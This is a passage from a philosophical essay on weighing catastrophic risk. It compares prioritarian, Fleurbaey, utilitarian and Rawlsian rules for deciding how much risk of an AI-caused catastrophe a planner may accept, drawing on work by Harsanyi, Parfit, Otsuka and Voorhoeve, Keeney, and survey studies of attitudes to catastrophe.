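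John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem shows that this conflict is hard to escape. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) summarises the theorem as saying that a planner who ranks policies by expected social value and obeys the Pareto principle must simply add up people's well-being, perhaps with fixed weights. For example, Ann and Bob can have 2 units each, or a coin toss can give one of them 4 and the other nothing. Each expects 2 units either way, so a planner guided by their prospects must be indifferent. But the toss always leaves one person with 4 and the other with 0, and it should not matter which. If the planner also values the toss by its possible results, they must consider this unequal outcome exactly as good as 2 units each. Anyone who cares about distribution therefore has to give up one of the two conditions. Ex post prioritarians give up ex ante Pareto, and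 ex ante prioritarians stop valuing a gamble by its possible results.

### The objection from a single life

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) uses one-person cases to argue against prioritarianism as a whole. Their later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, makes the argument with a variant of Nagel's family example. Cathy, a healthy teenager, has a 50% chance of developing a serious physical disability. Her parents must make a permanent choice now between a city with specialist treatment and a suburb where she would flourish if she stayed healthy. In the city, her well-being would be 39 with the disability and 60 without it. In the suburb, it would be 30 with it and 70 without it. Her expected well-being is therefore 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb.

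The argument runs as follows.

1. One option has higher expected well-being for Cathy than another exactly when a calm, fully informed person who thought only of her interests would prefer it for her.
2. If nobody else's well-being is at issue, her parents may choose the option with the higher expected well-being, which is the suburb.
3. With enough priority (the square root is enough), ex post prioritarianism implies that they ought to choose the city.
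4. Ex post prioritarianism is therefore mistaken.

Given the first premise, Cathy's parents cannot defend the city by saying that a sensible person would be wary of ending up at 30, because the scale already includes any such wariness. The second premise rests on what they could tell her afterwards. Even if she became disabled in the suburb, they could say that they had weighed both of her possible futures for her sake alone and had done the best they could with what they knew. They could not say anything like this to a disabled child if only her healthy sister could ever have gained from the suburb.

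Otsuka and Voorhoeve have another argument, which works even if the parents should give some extra weight to the future in which Cathy is disabled. Denise and Edmund would each have 60 in the city. In the suburb, Denise has an even chance of falling to 50 or rising to a little over 70, and Edmund is unaffected. Suppose the possible gain is just large enough to make the move permissible. In a second version, Denise would still get the gain if things went well, but Edmund would suffer the loss if they went badly. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the move is now wrong, because Edmund runs a risk with no chance of a benefit. An ex post prioritarian scores both versions the same. Rawls complained that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. On this argument, prioritarians make the opposite mistake and treat one person's possible futures as if they belonged to different people.

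In *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, Algander and Reisner (2016) reply that prioritarians deny that the parents may choose the suburb, so an argument against prioritarianism can't assume it. The 2009 article had cited surveys in which people choosing for themselves were indifferent between partly treating a very severe impairment and curing a slight one. When half of a group would have each condition, they preferred to treat the severe one. Algander and Reisner note that the answers about a single person may express prudence and not a moral judgement, which weakens the surveys as evidence. The difficulty remains for someone who hasn't yet chosen a view and still wants to know what the city does for Cathy that could justify a worse prospect.

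Parfit answered that an option that gives someone worse prospects may turn out better for them, and the city would be better for Cathy in the future where she is worse off. He also argued that people who must choose for somebody they can't consult should be more cautious than that person might reasonably be. In one of his cases, doctors are treating Dick, who is unconscious and equally likely to become very severely or only slightly disabled. They can either partly cure the severe condition or completely cure the slight one, and the complete cure would be a slightly greater benefit. Parfit thinks they should treat the severe condition, but if Dick were awake and preferred the other treatment, they should respect his choice.

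This appeal to autonomy gives prioritarians a way to treat one-person cases differently. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to block it by imagining a child too young to have well-informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, answer that the child's well-being then has to be judged by a list of things that are good for people whatever they want, and many prioritarians reject such lists. With AI, autonomy can favour either caution or taking the gamble. Governments that impose a gamble without asking anyone are in the position of Dick's doctors and have reason to be cautious. But if well-informed people would willingly take the gamble, Parfit's own reply gives governments a reason to let them.

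Parfit accepts that Edmund's case differs from Denise's, and explains the difference by giving priority both to people with poor prospects and to people whose lives turn out badly. Suppose doctors can either ensure that Jack and Jill both live to 70, or take a gamble that is equally likely to add 20 years to one of their lives or to take 10 years from one. If Jack faces both the possible gain and the possible loss, his life expectancy rises to 75. If Jack faces the possible loss and Jill the possible gain, his falls to 65 and hers rises to 80. The doctors have less reason to gamble in the second case, because more of the expected benefit goes to the person with the better prospect. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this combined view more plausible than either pure version, but object that it still sometimes favours the city for Cathy and that it gives no weight to whether people's fates are linked.

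### Shared fates and opposite fates

Such links matter most clearly when two people each start at 25 and face the gamble between 35 and 16. A single coin toss could make them rise or fall together, or it could raise one and lower the other. Each person's expected well-being is 25.5 in both versions, so an ex ante planner accepts the gamble in either case.

That is hard to defend when one person wins only if the other loses. The planner knows before the toss that somebody will end up at 16 so that somebody else can reach 35. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that expected well-being is a reasonable guide when nothing better is available, but should give way when we can overcome the ignorance behind it. Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in climate that will either help high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution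 of well-being will be much worse. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, an ex ante planner must call the change harmless despite knowing that its result will be bad.

Gustafsson shows that the ex ante planner can't even rely on satisfying ex ante Pareto once choices come in sequence. Alice and Bob each have a well-being of 1. A fair coin decides which of them would benefit from a project, and the planner then decides whether to run it. The project would raise the winner to 1 + δ + ε and lower the loser to 1 − δ, where δ and ε are positive. Because g is strictly concave, we can choose the two numbers so that

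g(1) − g(1 − δ) > g(1 + δ + ε) − g(1).

After the toss, no uncertainty is left. Refusing scores 2g(1) and going ahead scores g(1 + δ + ε) + g(1 − δ), which is lower by the inequality. The planner therefore refuses, whoever won the toss. But before the toss, a plan to go ahead in either case would have given Alice and Bob each an expected well-being of

½(1 + δ + ε) + ½(1 − δ) = 1 + ε/2.

Refusing gives them only 1. By choosing what looks best each time, the planner carries out a plan that gives both worse prospects.

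A government could face such a sequence with AI. It might approve the development of a system while nobody knows which workers or countries will benefit, and decide whether to deploy it once that is clear. An ex ante planner might start the project because it improves everyone's prospects and later stop it for the sake of the people who would lose from it.

The planner could avoid the problem by choosing the best plan at the outset and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that no moment is the natural outset. If the outset is each decision-maker's first choice, two people who decide at different points can still carry out the worse plan together. If it is the beginning of time, it is unclear that people who might never have existed had any expected well-being then. After the toss, sticking to the plan also means knowingly lowering one person to 1 − δ to benefit someone who will be better off,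 which priority to the worse off was supposed to prevent.

### Scoring each outcome by its equal equivalent

Fleurbaey's criterion treats the two versions of the coin toss differently. It uses Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, the equal level of well-being that would be as good as an unequal distribution. The planner first finds this level for each possible outcome and then takes the probability-weighted average:

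E[g⁻¹((g(w₁) + … + g(w_N)) / N)].

The inverse function g⁻¹ turns the average score back into units of well-being. If the two people gain or lose together, each outcome is equal, so its equivalent is 35 or 16. The average of these equivalents is 25.5, and the planner accepts. If one gains when the other loses, one person ends up at 35 and the other at 16 however the coin lands. Using square roots, the equivalent of that distribution is about 24.6, and the planner refuses.

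Fleurbaey derives this form from three conditions. First, if one policy's result is at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, the policy is at least as good overall. Second, if everyone is sure to end up as well off as everyone else, a policy that raises everyone's expected well-being is better. Third, when there is no risk, making everyone better off is an improvement. By the first condition, replacing each possible outcome of a gamble with the equal distribution that is just as good leaves the gamble as good as before. Everyone is now equally well off in each state, so by the second condition the planner must go by their common expected well-being, which is the average of the equivalents.

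The planner therefore follows people's prospects when everyone wins or loses together, but may override those prospects when they don't. Fleurbaey defends this difference by appealing to what the planner knows. If one person's loss is another's gain, the planner knows what the final distribution will be, but not who will end up where in it. Ann and Bob are indifferent about their coin toss only because neither knows who will win, so a planner who goes by their indifference is deferring more to their ignorance than to their interests. If everyone wins or loses together, the planner knows nothing important that they don't.

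Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, uses Fleurbaey's criterion to defend prioritarianism against an example of Toby Ord's. One policy gives two people either 4 units of well-being each or 100 each, with equal chances. Another is certain to give one of them 36 and the other 49. The gamble keeps them equal and gives each a higher expected well-being, 52 units. But if well-being is weighted by taking its square root, the gamble's ex post score is 12 and the safe policy's is 13. Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, considers it a serious problem that prioritarians can prefer an option that is more unequal, lower in total and worse for everyone in expectation. Fleurbaey's criterion avoids the problem because it scores the gamble at 52 and the safe policy at 42.25.

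Alexandrie argues that ranking outcomes by the sum of g when there is no risk does not determine how to rank gambles. Any increasing function of that sum ranks risk-free outcomes in the same order, and a planner can take the expected value of any such function. The philosopher David McCarthy defines prioritarianism more narrowly, so that two gambles are equally good if each person has the same chance of each level of well-being in both. The shared and opposite coin tosses must then be equally good. Alexandrie replies that Parfit's original lecture did not discuss risk, and that the shared toss at least offers a chance that nobody ends up badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve recommend the same kind of criterion but call it egalitarian. Under either name, the criterion loses some of the priority view's simplicity, because the planner can no longer assess each person's prospects separately.

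That has an awkward consequence when a gamble affects only some people. Suppose only the poor in the two-group society bear the risk of the mild catastrophe, and only they would gain. A poor person at 25 could rise to 44 or fall to 16, and the gamble improves their prospects at any risk below 68%. Fleurbaey's planner refuses it above 64% because of how well off the unaffected rich are. An ex post planner refuses above 62%. The dead are also unaffected, so their well-being could influence decisions about future risks. A planner can leave them out, but then the evaluation changes as people die. Fleurbaey proves that a planner who always respects a subgroup's prospects when its members share a risk, and also meets the condition about states of the world, must use a weighted sum of well-being.

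Fleurbaey also describes a family of rules that reduces the problem by weighting people according to their rank in each outcome. These rules follow everyone's expected well-being as long as people's ranks stay the same across outcomes. Buchak's weights, averaged over outcomes, form one such rule. Since the poor stay below the rich throughout the example, a planner using this rule would accept the gamble up to the poor's own limit of 68%.

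### Rich and poor under the three rules

When the catastrophe hits both groups, the ex post, ex ante and Fleurbaey rules give the following break-even risks, all calculated using the square root. The mild catastrophe leaves the poor at 16 and the rich at 64, and the deep one leaves the poor at 4 and the rich at 9.

| Who gains | Catastrophe | Utilitarian | Ex post | Fleurbaey | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
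| Rich | Mild | 42% | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| Poor | Mild | 42% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Rich | Deep | 17% | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Poor | Deep | 17% | 15% | 22% | 22% |

Under Fleurbaey's criterion, today's distribution has an equivalent of 49, and the mild catastrophe lowers the equivalent to 36, a loss of 13. Success raises it by 7.25 if the rich gain, so the break-even risk is 7.25/20.25, or 36%. If the poor gain, the equivalent rises by 12.1 and the break-even risk is 12.1/25.1, or 48%.

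An ex ante planner uses each group's expected well-being. If the rich would gain, a risk of p gives the poor an expected 25 − 9p and the rich 100 − 36p. The square roots of these add up to today's total of 14 when p is 36%. This exactly matches Fleurbaey's result because the rich would have four times the well-being of the poor after either success or catastrophe, so the risk doesn't affect their relative positions.

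The gap between average well-being and its equivalent measures the loss from inequality. Today it is 53 − 49, or 4 units. After the mild catastrophe the average is 40 and the equivalent 36, so the loss is still 4. By this measure the catastrophe creates no new inequality, and Fleurbaey's planner counts it as no worse than a utilitarian would. The limit differs from 42% only because success changes the loss, raising it to 6.25 if the gains go to the rich and reducing it to 1.4 if they go to the poor. The ex post limits are three percentage points lower in both cases because the ex post planner is also averse to the difference between the good outcome and the bad one.

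When the catastrophe is deep, the choice of rule can determine whether priority to the worst off raises or lowers the limit on acceptable risk. If the poor would gain, the ex post limit is below the utilitarian one, while the other two rules raise the limit to 22%. Prioritarians who agree on the value of every certain outcome can therefore disagree about whether to be more or less cautious than a utilitarian.

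### When everyone falls together

The disagreement is simplest when everyone is alike, as in Jones's growth model. Planners who apply priority ex ante, or who follow Fleurbaey's approach, then accept exactly as much risk as a utilitarian. Only ex post priority lowers the limit on acceptable risk, and it does so against everyone's expected interests. Fleurbaey also sees no reason to be especially averse to losses that strike everyone at once. He suspects this aversion appeals to people because they worry about later generations, whom the calculation can include directly.

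In the two-group gambles in the table, the ex post rule isn't open to the objection that it overrides the interests of the people it is meant to protect. If only the rich would gain, any risk at all worsens the prospects of the poor, so a planner who refuses the gamble is acting in their interests. If only the poor would gain, they might well want to go ahead, but the rich would risk a loss with no possible benefit. Since one group's prospects worsen in each case, ex ante Pareto doesn't apply to either gamble.

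To test the charge, suppose that success would raise the poor from 25 to 36 and the rich from 81 to 100. With the mild catastrophe, the gamble improves everyone's prospects if the risk is below 53%. An ex post planner who uses square roots accepts risks up to 50%, so few decisions would change. With the stronger priority of η = 2, that limit falls to 36%. With the deep catastrophe and η = 2, the gamble improves everyone's prospects at any risk below 21%, but the ex post planner refuses risks above about 5%. Fleurbaey's planner, with the same η, accepts risks up to 31%, because the gamble gives the poor good prospects even at risks that the rich would want to refuse. The charge is therefore serious when the catastrophe is deep and the priority is strong.

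Parfit thinks very bad lives deserve extra weight even when there is no inequality. In one of his cases, everyone will either suffer greatly or be very happy, with equal chances. We can either relieve some of the suffering if it comes or provide a slightly larger benefit if the happiness comes. Parfit thinks we should relieve the suffering, though this gives everyone a smaller expected benefit. Voorhoeve responded that we may have a special reason to relieve suffering that doesn't depend on how well a life goes overall. Parfit also compares a hell in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one in which a billion people each suffer for a minute. The second contains more suffering in total, but the first seems worse. Neither contains any inequality, so concern about inequality can't explain why. The comparison supports giving extra weight to terrible lives, but it is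 weaker support for overruling people about their own risks, because it involves no gamble and the victims are different people in each hell.

How far Parfit's reply justifies a stricter AI limit depends on how the planner measures well-being. On Otsuka and Voorhoeve's scale, the numbers already include all the weight that a rational person would give to a large loss in their own life, so applying g to each outcome adds more caution than people would want for themselves. If the planner counts years of life, as Bostrom does in the simplest version of his model, the numbers may leave out some of that caution, and a concave function could restore it. This would better estimate what is good for each person, but would not by itself give priority to the worse off.

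A catastrophe that kills everyone at once can still leave them with unequal lifespans. In an example where every year of life counts equally, two people aged 64 and 4 would both live to 81 without AI and to 100 if it succeeds. If a disaster kills them now, they lose 47 years on average, but their equally distributed equivalent lifespan, calculated with square roots, falls by 56 years, from 81 to 25. The break-even risk is 29% for a utilitarian, 25% for Fleurbaey's planner and 20% for an ex post planner. Fleurbaey's planner is more cautious than a utilitarian because the two lifespans would be so unequal in a disaster. The child, who would lose 77 years or gain 19, has a better prospect with AI only if the risk is below about 19.8%, so an ex post planner who rejects risks above 20% isn't overriding an interest that both people share.

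## Does spreading risk fairly conflict with avoiding catastrophe?

Regulators who set limits on deadly risks also have to choose whether to look at people's prospects or at how their lives turn out. Risk equity is a preference for spreading a given total of risk more evenly across people, so it concerns prospects. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding many deaths at once when the expected number of deaths is the same, so it concerns outcomes. Many people would want a safety policy to satisfy both preferences. But Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a planner who scores policies by the number of deaths can't have both if people's risks are independent.

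### Two people with independent risks

Suppose two people die with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and neither death makes the other more likely. The chance that both die is p₁p₂, and the chance that exactly one dies is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. If the planner's utility is u₀ with no deaths, u₁ with one and u₂ with two, expected utility is

u₀ + (p₁ + p₂)(u₁ − u₀) + p₁p₂(u₀ − 2u₁ + u₂).

When the total risk p₁ + p₂ is fixed, only the last term can change, and the product p₁p₂ is largest when the two risks are equal. The planner therefore prefers equal risks only if u₀ − 2u₁ + u₂ is positive, meaning the average of u₀ and u₂ is higher than u₁. Such a planner would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one death for certain. Economists call this attitude risk-prone, the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

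For example, if one person faces a 20% risk of death and the other faces none, there is a 20% chance of one death and no chance of two. If each faces an independent 10% risk instead, the chance of exactly one death falls to 18%, but there is now a 1% chance of two. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. A planner who measures harm by the square of the number of deaths gets an expected harm of 0.20 for the unequal risks and 0.22 for the equal ones, and so would leave one person with all the risk. A planner who uses the square root gets 0.20 and 0.194, and so would divide the risk equally.

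The result holds for any number of people with independent risks, but in a large population the conflict is slight. Suppose a policy causes 100,000 expected deaths among a million people. If 100,000 of them are certain to die and the rest are safe, the death toll is exactly 100,000. If everyone faces an independent 10% risk, the death toll has a standard deviation of only 300. If a single event has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the standard deviation is 300,000. So whether people share the same danger matters far more to a catastrophe-averse planner than how equally they bear the risk.

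### When people share a danger

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended Keeney's result to correlated risks. For two people, the product p₁p₂ in the last term gives way to the actual probability that both die:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their risks. If each person faces a 10% risk, this probability can be anywhere from zero to 10%. It is zero if a lottery decides which of them will bear the whole 20% risk. Each then has a 10% chance of dying, but they never die together, and the possible death tolls are the same as if one named person had borne all the risk. In that case, equal prospects come at no cost in catastrophe.

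More generally, equalising two people's risks makes the outcome more catastrophic only if the correlation between their deaths is above a critical level afterwards. In one example from Bernard and colleagues, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy then gives each of them a risk of 3/8. If the correlation falls to about −0.07, the chance that both die is still 1/8. If it falls to −0.6, they never die together, so the policy makes the risks more equal and less catastrophic. Keeney's conflict remains whenever the correlation stays the same or rises.

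New technology can easily create this conflict. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which would even out the risks of good and bad drivers but might have a bug that crashes every car on the same day. An AI system that a whole society depends on could have the same effect. Human extinction is the extreme case, because everyone faces the same probability of death and everyone dies together. A planner who cared only about risk equity could not object to how that risk is distributed, even though no other distribution would be more catastrophic.

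A planner can also reduce the correlation without changing anyone's risk. Suppose a single AI system runs essential services for everyone and has a 1% chance of failing and killing them all. If ten independent systems each served a tenth of the population and had the same 1% chance of killing the people they served, each person's risk would still be 1%. The chance that everyone dies would become negligible, but the chance that at least one system fails would rise to 9.6%. A catastrophe-averse planner would accept that exchange. Ten copies of the same model would not be independent, because they would share flaws.

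With more than two people, a planner judging how catastrophic a policy is has to know how deaths would cluster across the whole population, not just the correlation between each pair. Bernard and colleagues describe three people whose risks are uncorrelated in every pair, both before and after a policy equalises two of those risks. The policy increases the variance of the death toll, yet the chance that all three die falls from 1/8 to zero.

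For AI, nobody knows with any confidence how people's risks depend on one another. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner who knows each person's risk but not this dependence. If one person bears the whole 20% risk, the planner knows there is a 20% chance of one death and an 80% chance of none. If two people bear 10% each, the chance that both die could be anything from zero to 10%. The paper proves that making risks more equal always widens the range of possibilities in this way. A catastrophe-averse planner who gives any weight to the worst possibility would therefore leave all the risk with one person, which few people would consider fair.

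### What priority to the worse off adds

Keeney's planner considers only the number of deaths, while a prioritarian considers how well each person's life goes. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares utilitarian and prioritarian planners on both risk equity and catastrophe aversion. The table illustrates the results with two people, each of whom has a lifetime well-being of 81 if they live and 16 if they die now. The prioritarians in the table apply a square root to each person's well-being.

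| Planner | One 20% risk, or two independent 10% risks? | One certain death, or a coin toss that kills both or neither? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Ex post prioritarian | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Two equal risks | Indifferent if the victim is chosen at random |
| Fleurbaey's criterion | Two equal risks | Coin toss |
| Ex post prioritarian with added catastrophe aversion | One 20% risk | One certain death |

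An ex post prioritarian subtracts √81 − √16 = 5 points for each death, however many other people die. One certain death leaves a score of 9 + 4 = 13. The coin toss leaves either 18 or 8, which also averages 13, so the planner is indifferent between the two. In Keeney's formula, u₀ − 2u₁ + u₂ is 18 − 26 + 8 = 0, so the planner also has no preference about how evenly people share a risk.

An ex ante prioritarian prefers equal risks because the person facing the 20% risk has worse prospects, but ignores whether people would die together. If the certain death would be that of a named person, the planner prefers the coin toss because it is fairer to that person.

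Fleurbaey's criterion, which scores each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, ranks the coin toss above one certain death, even when the victim would be chosen at random. One death leaves one person at 81 and the other at 16, which gives an equivalent of 42.25. The coin toss leaves both at 81 or both at 16, for an average of 48.5. The planner would even accept a chance of almost 60% that both die to avoid one certain death because, as Hammitt and Treich note in *Fatality Risk Regulation* (2021), people who live or die together end up equally well off.

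That preference makes sense in some cases. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Schelling thought they should fly together, because each person's chance of survival is the same either way and splitting up would leave the survivors to grieve. The American President and Vice President, however, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

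Priority to the worse off therefore doesn't by itself make a planner especially averse to mass death. Ex post priority makes the planner more cautious about a disaster that would leave people very badly off, but it would add just as much caution about separate accidents that caused equally large losses to the same expected number of people.

A planner who wants to be catastrophe-averse has to add that attitude, and Adler and colleagues show that applying a second concave function to each outcome's total score is enough. If the second function is also a square root, one certain death scores √13, or 3.61, while the coin toss scores the average of √18 and √8, or 3.54. The planner now chooses the certain death, but also prefers to leave one person with the whole 20% risk, so Keeney's conflict returns. Like Fleurbaey's planner, this one may be swayed by the well-being of unaffected people.

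### What people choose in surveys

A government would find a catastrophe-averse limit easier to defend if the public were also averse to catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed survey experiments that asked people to choose between risky policies on behalf of others. Of the 19 results in their table, 13 showed acceptance of catastrophe, three showed aversion and three were mixed. In a 1984 study by Slovic and colleagues, for example, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person to reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300, although the second option would have saved more lives in expectation. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were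 worse.

Some of these results may show concern for fairness rather than tolerance of catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. An equal division would give everyone a 10% risk of death, while giving all of it to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one participant chose the equal division. The equal division is technically the more catastrophic option, but it raises the standard deviation of the death toll only from 2.96 to 3. Participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

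Hammerton and colleagues had found the opposite attitude with a similar question in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982). Of their 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 to an independent 1% risk of death for each person. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

The wording can also reverse the answer. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. 78% chose the gamble, but when the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When Druckman later described the options in terms of both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain result, roughly midway between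 the figures for the other two wordings. The type of hazard matters too. One experiment on nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, while another on road accidents found that people cared more about how often accidents happened than about how many people died in each.

Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that could kill billions. People may also be unable to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. In the four experiments of *The Risks We Dread* (2012), participants read that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. They were more afraid of 100 deaths than of 10, but no more afraid of 1,000 than of 100. If fear stops increasing at about 100 deaths, people who accept catastrophe in surveys may be failing to imagine its scale, a mistake they would correct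 on reflection.

Newer experiments don't settle the question. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, asked university students to choose between risks to other people's health. The students disliked unequal prospects. They were also averse to risk in the losses a group would suffer, which is closer to catastrophe aversion than most of the older results. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) covered much larger disasters. In one group, 213 of 257 people ranked no catastrophe as best, the death of 80% of humanity as worse and the death of everyone as worst. But people can give that ranking without being catastrophe-averse, because more deaths are worse. A direct test would have to keep the expected number of deaths the same, for instance by comparing a 1% chance of extinction with the certain death of 1% of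 humanity.

### Harm to the survivors

Some writers think catastrophe aversion is rational. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the usual argument for insurance to a scientific experiment that might cause a global disaster. On this argument, rational people are averse to risk, so N deaths must be at least N times as bad for society as one. But insurance makes sense because each further loss makes the same person poorer, and so hurts more than the one before. In a disaster, each death happens to a different person, and the last victim loses no more than the first. The argument needs some other reason why later deaths should count for more.

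Cass Sunstein imagines three environmental problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. One carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would do society far more than a million times as much harm as losing 200. The survivors would have lost most of the people who grow their food, treat their illnesses and run their government. Rheinberger and Treich report that when Sunstein surveyed people about choices involving up to 200 million deaths, respondents still leaned towards accepting the risk of catastrophe.

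Utilitarians and prioritarians can both accept this argument without any special attitude to large numbers, by counting the survivors' losses as well as the deaths. But suppose everyone starts equally well off and no survivor ends up worse off than the dead. If two-thirds of the population die, the survivors' losses can increase the total loss of well-being by at most half, which is too little to explain why 200 million deaths would be far more than a million times as bad as 200.

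The argument works better for a disaster that kills fewer people but ruins the lives of most of the rest. If a tenth of the population die, the survivors' combined losses could be up to nine times those of the dead. An AI disaster that destroyed food supplies or working government might be like this. Extinction leaves no survivors, so harm to society could make it worse than the sum of its deaths only because people who would have lived later never will.

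## Would Rawls's principles forbid the gamble?

A prioritarian lets a large enough gain for rich people outweigh a small loss for poor people, but Rawls's difference principle does not. Many readers also associate Rawls with maximin, the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst result is best. The two principles can give opposite answers about gambling with catastrophe, even though both seem to leave little room for it. The difference principle concerns the worst-off group of people, while maximin concerns the worst possible outcome.

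### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society in what he calls the original position. A veil of ignorance hides each person's class, talents, aims and character from them, so nobody can favour principles that suit their own case. Rawls argues that they would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of thought, political liberties such as the vote, and the integrity of the person. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that it compares whole economic systems, and that the least advantaged must do better under a just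 system than under any alternative.

Rawls measures how well off people are by their share of primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his two principles as "lexically ordered", meaning that the first takes absolute priority over the second, so no rise in incomes can justify a loss of basic liberty.

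A society that followed Rawls therefore could not accept an AI that made everyone rich but put a few people in permanent control of the state. The priority of liberty is harder to apply to a small chance of that result. If any chance counted as a loss of liberty, no amount of wealth could justify it, but a country could hardly keep an army either, since an army always carries some chance of a coup. It is more workable to compare how secure people's liberties would be with AI and without it. Even then, a ban on AI might reduce liberty somewhat if governments had to watch computer users closely to enforce it.

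### The worst-off group and the worst outcome

In the society of rich and poor, the poor start at 25 and the rich at 81. Success adds 19 to one group, and the mild catastrophe leaves the poor at 16 and the rich at 64. A planner who applies maximin to outcomes compares options by the lowest level of well-being that anyone might reach. That level is 25 without AI and 16 with it, so the planner refuses any risk above zero, no matter who would gain from success or how much.

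Rawls wrote the difference principle to compare social positions, not gambles. One way to extend it to gambles is to have a planner maximise the expected well-being of the worst-off group, with well-being standing in for primary goods. If only the rich would gain, a risk of p lowers the expected well-being of the poor from 25 to 25 − 9p, so this planner also refuses any risk. If the poor would gain, the planner accepts any risk below 68%, the level at which their expected gains equal their expected losses. The utilitarian limit is 42%, because a utilitarian also counts what the rich would lose.

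The gap widens if the catastrophe is deep and leaves the poor at 4 and the rich at 9. The poor could then lose 21 units, so their expected well-being rises as long as the risk is below 19/40, or 47.5%, whereas the utilitarian limit is 17%. The heavy losses of the rich don't affect the first limit because the poor would still be worse off than the rich. Despite its reputation for caution, the difference principle can therefore be far more permissive than maximizing the sum of well-being.

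Rawls encouraged the confusion between the two rules by using maximin reasoning in the original position. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later wrote that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. One reason is that people behind the veil could choose a society that guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximises average well-being. Because its worst positions would already be tolerable, they would have less reason to consider only the worst case. They would need a further argument about what citizens owe each other to prefer the difference principle to this arrangement.

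### Can tiny risks decide everything?

Harsanyi attacked maximin in a 1975 review of Rawls's theory. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of flying is death, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the job. For the same reason, maximin would forbid anyone from ever crossing a road.

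Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. He thought it made sense only when three conditions hold, at least to a high degree:

1. People have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that they can secure by following maximin.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The flight to Chicago fails the first condition because airlines have long safety records, and it fails the second because the better job matters a great deal. Rawls thought all three conditions held in the original position, where people settle the terms of their whole lives and the veil of ignorance hides the odds.

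The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle in a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*. Under precautionary principles, people should guard against serious harm before they have firm evidence that it will happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes them as one proposal for making decisions when the stakes are high and we lack important information, such as probabilities. On Gardiner's version, we should follow maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are realistic. The last requirement prevents far-fetched disasters from blocking every decision.

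AI seems to meet the first condition. Rawls distinguished risk, which is based on objective evidence such as accident frequencies or actuarial tables, from uncertainty, where people have only sketchy intuitions. No one has a frequency table for AI catastrophes. Surveys of AI researchers collect opinions, and Jones's danger levels are only illustrative. But the lack of a precise probability matters only when the limit on acceptable risk falls within the range of credible estimates. If those estimates all lay between 1% and 30%, a limit of 47.5% would allow the gamble and a limit of 0.1% would forbid it, whichever estimate was right.

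The second condition holds for some people but not others. If utility has a ceiling, as in Jones's model with γ = 2, even infinite wealth would add little to the life of an average American, who can secure most of what matters by refusing the gamble. A person who lacks food or is dying of an illness that AI might cure has no decent minimum to fall back on. Maximin would protect a position that is already bad for them, while the possible gain would lift them to that minimum. Since these people are among the worst off, it would be odd to ignore their gains in the name of the worst off.

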